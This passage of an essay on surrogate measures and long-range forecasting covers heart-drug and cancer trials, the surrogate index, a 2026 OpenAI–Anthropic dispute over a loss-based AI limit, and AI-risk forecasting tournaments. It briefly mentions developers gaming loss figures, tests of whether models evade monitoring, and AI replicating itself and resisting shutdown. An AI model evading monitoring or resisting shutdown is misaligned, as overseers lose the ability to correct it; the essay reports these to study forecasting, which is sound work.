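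The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the United States in 1987. People who survive a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors were already prescribing drugs to suppress these beats. The CAST investigators first gave each patient a drug and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate for sudden death. They then took the patients whose beats it had suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue the drug or switch to a placebo.

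Among patients assigned to encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, 63 of 755 (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) in the matching placebo group. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died that way, compared with 16 on placebo. The extra beats were mostly a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs could themselves cause fatal rhythms.

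The harm was visible only because the trial compared deaths between randomised groups. More data on extra heartbeats would have made the drugs look even better.

### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

CAST is one memorable failure, so it is weak evidence of how often surrogates fail. Cancer drugs provide a larger sample. According to *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, the two surrogates that trials use most are response rate, the fraction of patients whose tumours shrink by 30% or more, and progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval based on such evidence, but the company must later confirm a clinical benefit.

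*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* followed 90 of the 97 accelerated approvals that the agency granted for cancer between 2012 and 2020, each covering one drug for one use. Of the 90, 27 (30%) had evidence of longer survival, 30 (33%) had no evidence of it, and 33 (37%) had an unknown effect. Depending on how the unknown cases turn out, the true success rate of these surrogates could be anywhere from 30% to 67%. *An empirical analysis of overall survival* summarises an older analysis of approvals from 2008 to 2012. Two-thirds of those approvals relied on a surrogate, and after about four and a half years on the market, 86% of the drugs approved that way had either failed to show a gain in survival or had an unknown effect on it.

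Finding no evidence that a drug extends survival doesn't prove that it fails to. Patients in the control group often receive the new drug once their cancer grows, which shrinks the difference in survival even if the drug works. Patients also care about living better as well as longer. Surrogates let through some drugs that don't extend life, but these drugs as a group don't extend it by much, even in trials that measure survival directly. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* covered treatments approved from 2006 to January 2025 and found a typical gain of 2.1 months in trials with survival as a primary endpoint.

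The later confirmation is the part of the system most relevant to forecasting, but it often doesn't establish that patients live longer. By the time of the study, the FDA had verified the benefit of 51 of the 90 approvals, 23 were still awaiting a decision, and 16 had been withdrawn. Only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival, so at least 24 of the 51 verified approvals lacked it. A confirmatory trial can itself rely on progression-free survival, in which case one surrogate is used to confirm another.

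### The surrogate index

One early measurement seldom captures everything a treatment does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several into a single prediction of the late outcome. The method needs two datasets. The older one records both the early measurements and the late outcome for people who may never have had the treatment. The newer one comes from an experiment that has run only long enough to collect the early measurements.

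The analyst first uses the old data to estimate a prediction rule, μ(S, X) = E[L | S, X], which gives the average late outcome L among people with early measurements S and background characteristics X, such as age and education. The analyst then applies the rule to everyone in the new experiment to get each person's predicted late outcome, called the surrogate index. The estimated long-run effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

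Suppose old records show that people who work in none of the first six quarters work 30% of the time over nine years, and that each early quarter in work adds 8 percentage points. A new training course raises the average number of early quarters worked from 2 to 2.5. The index estimate of the long-run effect is then half of 8, or 4 percentage points. The real method can also take into account which quarters people worked, so that someone who has just found a job is treated differently from someone who has just lost one.

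*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this calculation.

- *Unconfoundedness.* Nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the treatment in the new experiment and how they fare. Random assignment takes care of this.
- *Surrogacy.* Given S and X, the treatment carries no further information about L. This is Prentice's criterion, with several surrogates in place of one.
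- *Comparability.* Given S and X, the late outcome has the same distribution in the old data as in the new experiment.

Only the first can be ensured by the study's design. Adding more early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible, since each may capture another way the treatment affects the outcome, but it does not remove hidden common causes of the early measurements and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) analyses a case in which such causes make the surrogate estimate too high, and notes that a change to an online service could raise users' short-term engagement while lowering the number who stay.

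### Checking the index against late results

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a California job-training experiment with nine years of follow-up data. Using only employment rates from the first six quarters, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard error of this early estimate, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate from the full nine years. Getting the same precision by waiting would have taken about 2.4 times as many participants. The early estimate is more precise because two people with the same early record can have very different later careers for reasons unrelated to the training, which adds noise only to the direct estimate.

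This impressive result came from a favourable setting. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the relation between early and late employment was estimated from trainees in Riverside and held in three other Californian cities. The post contrasts this with a job training trial in Guatemala, where analysts had to estimate the relation from Mexican social security data. Athey and colleagues also knew that six quarters were enough only because they could check against the nine-year results. An analyst in year two would have had to guess how many quarters were needed. *The Surrogate Index*, a summary of the work by the research group Opportunity Insights, announces a plan for a public library of such indices, which would let later analysts choose surrogates that had already passed a test.

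Economists repeated the comparison on nine long-run randomised trials in development economics, and the surrogate estimates tended to fall below the effects eventually measured. This is probably in part because the programmes also worked through channels that no early survey had measured. Hidden common causes produced an error in the opposite direction in the previous example, so an analyst cannot correct for both by shifting every estimate the same way. Underestimates are safer than overestimates for a funder deciding whether a programme is worth paying for, but they would be dangerous if the late outcome were a side effect.

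Companies can run this check more often, because they experiment constantly and wait less time for long-term outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which newspaper subscribers should get a discount. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from those calculated later with actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing subscribers by the index also beat the company's existing practice, while choosing them by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat it. Both methods used much the same early data, and the index's advantage came from having learned how those data related to the late outcome. The simplest shortcut in industry, the "autosurrogate", skips most of that learning. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on how companies estimate long-run effects, describes it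 as taking the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of its long-run effect.

### When the measurement becomes a target

The Californian trainees had no reason to keep a job for exactly six quarters. If the state paid training companies according to how many trainees were in work after six quarters, the companies would look for jobs that lasted that long, even if those jobs were unlikely to lead to later employment. Early employment would rise, but it would predict later employment less well than before. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The surrogate index's comparability condition would fail because the analyst learned the rule from people who were not trying to influence the measurement.

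A dispute between two AI companies in late 2026 concerns this problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that developers share a measure called perplexity and use it to inform common safety standards. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and rewards strengthen behaviour that succeeds. Perplexity measures how well the model does at the pretraining task. Its logarithm, also called pretraining loss, is the average logarithmic score of the model's predictions on text it has not seen, with the sign reversed so that lower is better.

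Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Loss is the surrogate here, and the late outcome is a capability that developers could not control. Loss is attractive because it has stayed the same measure for years, whereas ordinary tests go out of date as models master them. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its own computer code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know which.

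Pretraining loss would soon reach a limit in that range. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

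First, loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison Kaplan drew from OpenAI's data, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
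| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

This fails Prentice's criterion, which requires that once we know a model's loss, knowing how much reinforcement learning it received doesn't improve our prediction of its capability. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues similarly that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that time came from later stages of training.

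The other two drawbacks are forms of Goodhart's law. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Kaplan thinks a developer could adjust its training to make the loss figure look worse without making the model less capable, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. He also expects a limit on pretraining to lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings where a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, from the same post, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

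The first objection is the strongest, since it rests on published figures and Pachocki concedes it. He also acknowledges that each company measures loss on its own data, so the figures can't be compared directly, and that nobody knows how low loss can go. The second and third objections are predictions about how companies would respond to a rule that doesn't exist yet. They count most against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements.

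Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. Like a surrogate index, several measurements together cover more routes to a dangerous capability, and they are harder to game all at once. But the capability score has the same problem as the ordinary tests that Pachocki chose loss to avoid, as does any indicator built from tasks, including the length of task that AI agents can complete. No historical data set records which combinations of these measurements came before a loss of control.

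### Questions with no past cases

Most long-range questions resemble that last case. Nobody can fit a prediction rule for human extinction, calculate its standard error or test it on a second sample. The ministry is somewhat better off, because it could study countries that have recorded resistance and deaths for decades and learn how deaths followed resistance. But it could not tell from the old data alone whether that relation would hold at home until 2046, with new drugs and an older population. It would have to judge how comparable the two situations are.

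The reasons for doubting a proxy in medicine and economics also apply to forecasting, but how much they matter depends on what the ministry wants to know. If it has already chosen programme A and only wants an earlier view of L, S need not meet Prentice's criterion, because forecasters need only the probability of L given S under programme A. The criterion matters when the ministry uses S to compare programmes, because the same levelling-off of resistance might predict fewer deaths under B than under A. Forecasters can then give P(L|S) separately for each programme, which forces them to consider how a programme might affect deaths without affecting resistance. A cluster of proxies should likewise cover different routes to the outcome, such as resistance in hospitals and the time patients wait for an effective drug.

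Asking cardiologists for conditional forecasts would not have saved the patients in CAST. In 1986 they would probably have said that patients were more likely to survive if a drug suppressed their extra heartbeats, and most of the evidence they had would have supported them. An organiser who pays out on an early result should therefore hold back some of the reward until the late result arrives, if it ever will, and should not treat a second proxy as confirmation of the first.

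A forecaster who bets on the resistant share of infections usually cannot change it, but the officials who run programme A can. If their budget depends on the figure, they can lower it by having laboratories test more patients with mild infections, which are less often resistant. The ministry can make this harder by fixing in advance which patients the laboratories test and by assigning the measurement to someone whose budget does not depend on the result.

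## Does near-term accuracy show whose long-range forecasts to trust?

Early results can also help an organiser choose between forecasters. Suppose one adviser gives programme A a 70% chance of cutting deaths by a fifth by 2046, and another gives it 20%. The ministry could ask both to answer forty questions that resolve by 2029, on topics such as drug approvals, hospital budgets and vaccination rates, and then give more weight to whoever scored better. This assumes that forecasters who are more accurate over three years will also be more accurate over twenty, but it doesn't require any of the forty questions to be a good proxy for deaths in 2046.

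This method also needs the advisers to differ in both their early accuracy and their long-range forecasts. In the two main attempts to use it, one of these differences was missing.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some questions were due to resolve within a few years, and others were about the year 2100. Participants also had incentives to write arguments that would make other people's forecasts more accurate.

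The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

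By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate on these as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

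Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Anyone who habitually expects things to go on as before will score well on such questions, but a good score is little evidence of whether that person would foresee an exception such as extinction.

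AI was an exception to the trend. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four AI questions. The first three questions concern standard tests of language models, covering competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension. The last concerns gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

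| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by less. The four surprises were not independent, because all of them came from AI models improving faster than people had expected. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI by about three to one. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the surprises were independent, would make the evidence look much stronger, at 65 to one.

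Superforecasters were more accurate than experts about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate, a difference that an overall score hides.

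The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. Keeping only the most accurate forecasters would therefore leave the typical estimate of the risk much the same.

Near-term accuracy may still be a useful guide, because thirty-eight questions are too few to separate skill from luck, and luck in the scores weakens any correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as 0.15. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether artificial general intelligence exists, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom will decide. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that it will exist by then, and experts gave 9%.

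In the meantime, combining forecasts is more useful than choosing whose to trust. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain several times larger than the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the institute looked for questions that would resolve early and do more to settle the dispute over AI. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. They found the concerned participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a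 year, for at least a million years.

The participants read background material, argued online and met in moderated video calls. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

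The participants and the research team came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Both groups made quick forecasts on 33 questions and slower ones on another four. The table gives the medians for six of these 37 questions. Its last two columns show each group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens by 2030 and if it does not. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the first estimate and calculated the second.

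| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk (concerned) | Risk (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
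| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |

The event in the first row was the best 2030 crux for narrowing the disagreement. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, it was expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

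That row also shows how a group can score better on the early question without settling the late one. If evaluators do make such a finding, the concerned group will have given it 25 times the probability that the sceptics did, and will score clearly better under any proper scoring rule. The sceptics expected that they would then raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, but the concerned group's estimate would still be 25 times as high.

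For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. That is sensible, but the answer to such a question depends on people's opinions, and it doesn't identify the evidence that would justify changing them.

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. People also interpret the same event through their own theories. If told that an AI has resisted being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute adds that a single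 question is unlikely to resolve a large disagreement, since people who had such a question would already disagree less. Several results together might do more, but the study did not test how participants would react to them.

### Theories that agree until late

The two groups agree about the future more than their headline forecasts suggest. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. They gave chances of 40% and 30%, respectively, that AI would lead to at least one of a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about the time in between. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

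Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in the tournament, where people strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They interpret this as people looking for confirming evidence once an outcome is less likely to embarrass them. The pattern would also appear if these people sincerely believed that AI becomes dangerous only after it far exceeds human ability, and so expected the first few years to look ordinary. Short-range scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, because we would expect unremarkable short-range forecasts under either one.

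### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

The other main attempt, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), scored much older forecasts, made by specialists and well-educated generalists in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years and, in 1997, also that particular borders would change or regions secede.

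Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When they gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Their score worsened only from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, and they stayed ahead throughout, so an early advantage can last for decades.

Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the others. Errors on border questions also grew two and a half times as fast with forecast range as errors on nuclear questions. This suggests that the health ministry should use early questions about infectious disease rather than a general test of forecasting, and check whether knowledge of the subject improves accuracy at all.

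But the evidence is thin. Only 13 people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The nuclear result depends on their forecasts about India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all tested weapons. Two of these countries count in both years' questions, and all three count at more than one forecast range, so the 126 comparisons in the significance test overlap heavily. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

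In 1997 they asked about nuclear war too. The table shows the average probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Forecasters | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better at 10 and 25 years. Their better scores cannot help us estimate the risk up to 2097, because the two groups agree about it. In the tournament, by contrast, forecasters held different long-range views, but the accurate forecasters did not favour any particular view.

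The groups may agree about 2097 partly because the others' short-range and long-range forecasts are inconsistent. If the yearly risk is constant, the specialists' 11% chance over 25 years becomes 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37%, over a century, which is close to the 40% they gave. The others' 18% becomes 55%, well above their 42%. If the others had extended their early forecast consistently, the groups would have disagreed about 2097, and the specialists' better record would have been a reason to prefer the lower figure.

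The specialists gave an 89% chance of 25 years without nuclear war and the others gave 82%, so the peace that followed was only 1.09 times as likely under the specialists' forecast. A war would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. For any rare catastrophe, a quiet period is weak evidence about who is right, and strong evidence would require the catastrophe to happen.

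### How accuracy changes with range

Public forecasting records give conflicting evidence on how fast accuracy declines with range. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, so the longer-range predictions appeared more accurate. On Metaculus, the community's combined forecast got worse with range, from 0.151 for forecasts under a year ahead to 0.169 for the longest ones.

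The PredictionBook result probably arises because people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future. Many concern striking events that usually don't happen, so forecasts that give them a low probability score well. On any one question, forecasts still tend to improve as the date approaches. A fair measure of how skill fades would therefore compare forecasts of the same event made at different times before it. Raw averages could mislead a ministry looking at an adviser's record, because a good score on ten-year questions may only mean that most of the events were improbable.

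On both sites, people also overestimated how likely events were, apparently more so at longer range. Even if a forecaster is well calibrated on questions about next year, their forecasts for ten years away may need correcting.

Long-range forecasts also tend to go wrong together. Rethink Priorities points out that the pandemic probably upset many predictions made in 2015 on otherwise unrelated subjects. A record of 100 ten-year forecasts may therefore contain much less independent evidence than 100 forecasts spread over many short periods.

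### AI indicators in 2026

Forecasters of AI now have leading indicators that change within months. One is the time horizon measured by METR, the evaluator that the collaboration had in mind for its best crux. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

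METR also reported that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. To show that a model has a horizon of several days, evaluators need tasks that take skilled people several days, and somebody has to time those people and check the answers. This makes the longer horizons, which are the more interesting ones, more expensive to measure.

The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts. Its update says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Nobody can observe how fast that laboratory would have moved without AI, so the estimate has the same weakness as the ministry's claim about programme B. The revision shows how the group responded to evidence, but it doesn't establish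 whether any forecast was right, so an organiser should not score other forecasters against it.

Faster progress alone also doesn't show whether to believe 20% or 0.12%. In 2023 both groups expected their estimates of the probability of catastrophe to hardly change if AI solved novel mathematics problems. Models have since solved long-standing mathematics problems, so something like this has happened, whatever the exact resolution criteria. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, this success alone should have barely changed the gap between the groups' estimates.

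The collaboration recorded six concerned participants lowering their forecasts while it was under way. Three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, gave the response of policymakers and the public to AI as one reason. This fits the concerned group's estimates on a separate crux, AI regulation, where its median was 18% if regulation came by 2030 and 28% if it did not. But these are only a few people, and they were reacting to several developments at once.

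A better check would be to ask all 22 participants for new forecasts and compare these with their conditional forecasts from 2023, though it would still be hard to attribute a change to any one event. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a stricter procedure, in which rival schools agree beforehand on how likely each thinks a result is and how much it would change their minds, and reviewers mark down anyone who explains away a loss. For time horizons, each forecaster would write down the figure she expects METR to publish next and what her estimate for 2100 will be if the actual figure is much higher or lower.

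## Can forecasters be scored against one another instead of against events?

The ministry can't yet score its advisers against what happens in 2046, but it can collect other people's forecasts for 2046 this week. Several schemes pay each forecaster according to how her answer compares with those forecasts. Since the payment doesn't depend on what happens, each scheme must be designed so that there is some other reason to expect an honest answer to earn the most.

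### Reciprocal scoring step by step

Under reciprocal scoring, an organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them at random into two teams that cannot talk to each other. Everyone forecasts the same question, and the organiser pays each forecaster according to the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median forecast. If that median is 40% for L, a forecaster who said 45% has an error of 0.0025, and one who said 70% has an error of 0.09. Forecasters can learn their scores within days.

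The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Those readers gained nothing by deciding for themselves which face was prettiest. Reciprocal scoring tries to avoid this problem by choosing the participants. If the other team consists of careful people who will research the question, the surest way to predict their answer is to research it too.

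Karger and colleagues, who proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give an example of how it can go wrong. Three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. A guess of zero takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million.

All three win if they all say 500 million, all say 100 million or all say zero. If they have all said zero or 100 million, anyone who switches alone to 500 million loses the prize. Each of the three outcomes is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only her own answer. Saying zero takes the least work.

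Karger and colleagues remove the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna does the modelling whatever the others do. Bob and Charlie know that someone like her is taking part, though they don't need to know who, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number. An answer of zero can then never match Anna's, so Bob and Charlie do the modelling too.

One forecaster like Anna is enough only because this prize requires everyone to agree. For real tournaments, the paper recommends paying forecasters by how close they are to the other team's median. If 49 members of a team of fifty say zero, the median is zero whatever the last member says. Forecasters therefore have to expect most of the other team to do the work, which is a much stronger assumption, though a fair one for people who care about their reputation for accuracy. The paper also suggests requiring everyone to contribute visibly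 to their team's discussion and having outside judges score the reasons they give.

### A test on questions with known answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast less accurately under this rule than under an ordinary one. They asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks away, including the oil price, new COVID-19 cases in India and the day's highest temperature in Central Park. For each quantity, participants gave a median estimate and four other percentiles to show how uncertain they were.

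The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In one group, the prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and in the control group, they went to people drawn at random. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so a more negative number is better.

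| Group | People | Error of the median estimate | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal group did as well as the Brier group (p = .40) and clearly better than the control group. It also spent about as long on the survey as the Brier group. On the secondary measure it did slightly worse (p = .03). This result is hard to interpret because the secondary measure adds up the squared distances of all five percentiles from the outcome, which penalises wide ranges even when the uncertainty is real. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two.

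The choice of reference panel is a bigger limitation. Participants in the reciprocal group were trying to match the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, who were competing for prizes based on what happened. The panel therefore had its own incentive to be accurate, and participants could not have changed its forecasts by agreeing on a lazy answer. The experiment shows that people forecast about as well when they try to match a good panel as when they try to predict the outcome. It did not test two teams scored only against each other, which is what the ministry would need for 2046. The questions also resolved within a month, and participants had recent data on each.

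### Ranking pandemic policies

The second study did use two teams, on questions that no event could resolve. In the summer of 2020, about two dozen highly accurate forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then estimated how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or each of two bundles of policies, with everything else held equal. The difference between the two figures was the policy's estimated effect.

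The two teams' rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, and the forecasters expected it to save more than 40,000 lives. The stay-at-home order alone ranked second, followed by a ban on gatherings of more than ten people and the mask mandate alone. Five policies ranked in the middle: a bundle of longer-term measures, mask distribution, school closures, money for testing, and restaurant closures. University closures, contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than fifty people ranked near the bottom, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked last.

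Karger and colleagues later compared this ranking with studies of policies that governments had adopted. A study of 114 European regions also found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that stricter mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Other analyses found relatively weak evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters had also ranked low. But several studies also found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. They may be right, but then the later evidence doesn't confirm the choice a government would have made from this list. The studies also used different measures and definitions, so the comparison can only show whether the ranking is plausible.

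One part of the exercise could be checked against actual deaths. The forecasters' median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 with no change in policy, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 their median was 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring does not penalise an error like this if both teams make it. If the other team's median was 110,000, a forecaster who also said 110,000 would have earned the full prize, and one who correctly said 400,000 would have earned very little.

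The paper responds to worries about bias by arguing that the forecasters have good records, so nobody gains by assuming that the others are biased. This is a good answer to a forecaster who suspects the other team of optimism and is tempted to make her own forecast more optimistic to match. It doesn't address a bias that both teams share without knowing it. For example, if both teams drew on the same epidemiological models, their forecasts would agree more closely whether or not the models were right.

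In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the nineteen forecasters who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. On average, they put the difference at about 15%.

The results can also depend on how people are divided into teams. Suppose an organiser had put the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk on one team and the sceptics on the other. A sceptic who wanted the prize would have answered about 20%, the concerned team's median, and a concerned participant who wanted it would have answered 0.12%, the sceptics' median. If the organiser had mixed the 22 people into two teams of 11, each team's median would have depended mostly on whether it happened to include six sceptics or five.

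### Why private knowledge pulls towards the consensus

A forecaster may know something the other team does not. Suppose everyone starts by giving L a 50% chance, and each forecaster then finds one piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. If her evidence favours L, she should give L an 80% chance. But the payment depends on the other team's median, so she has to predict that median.

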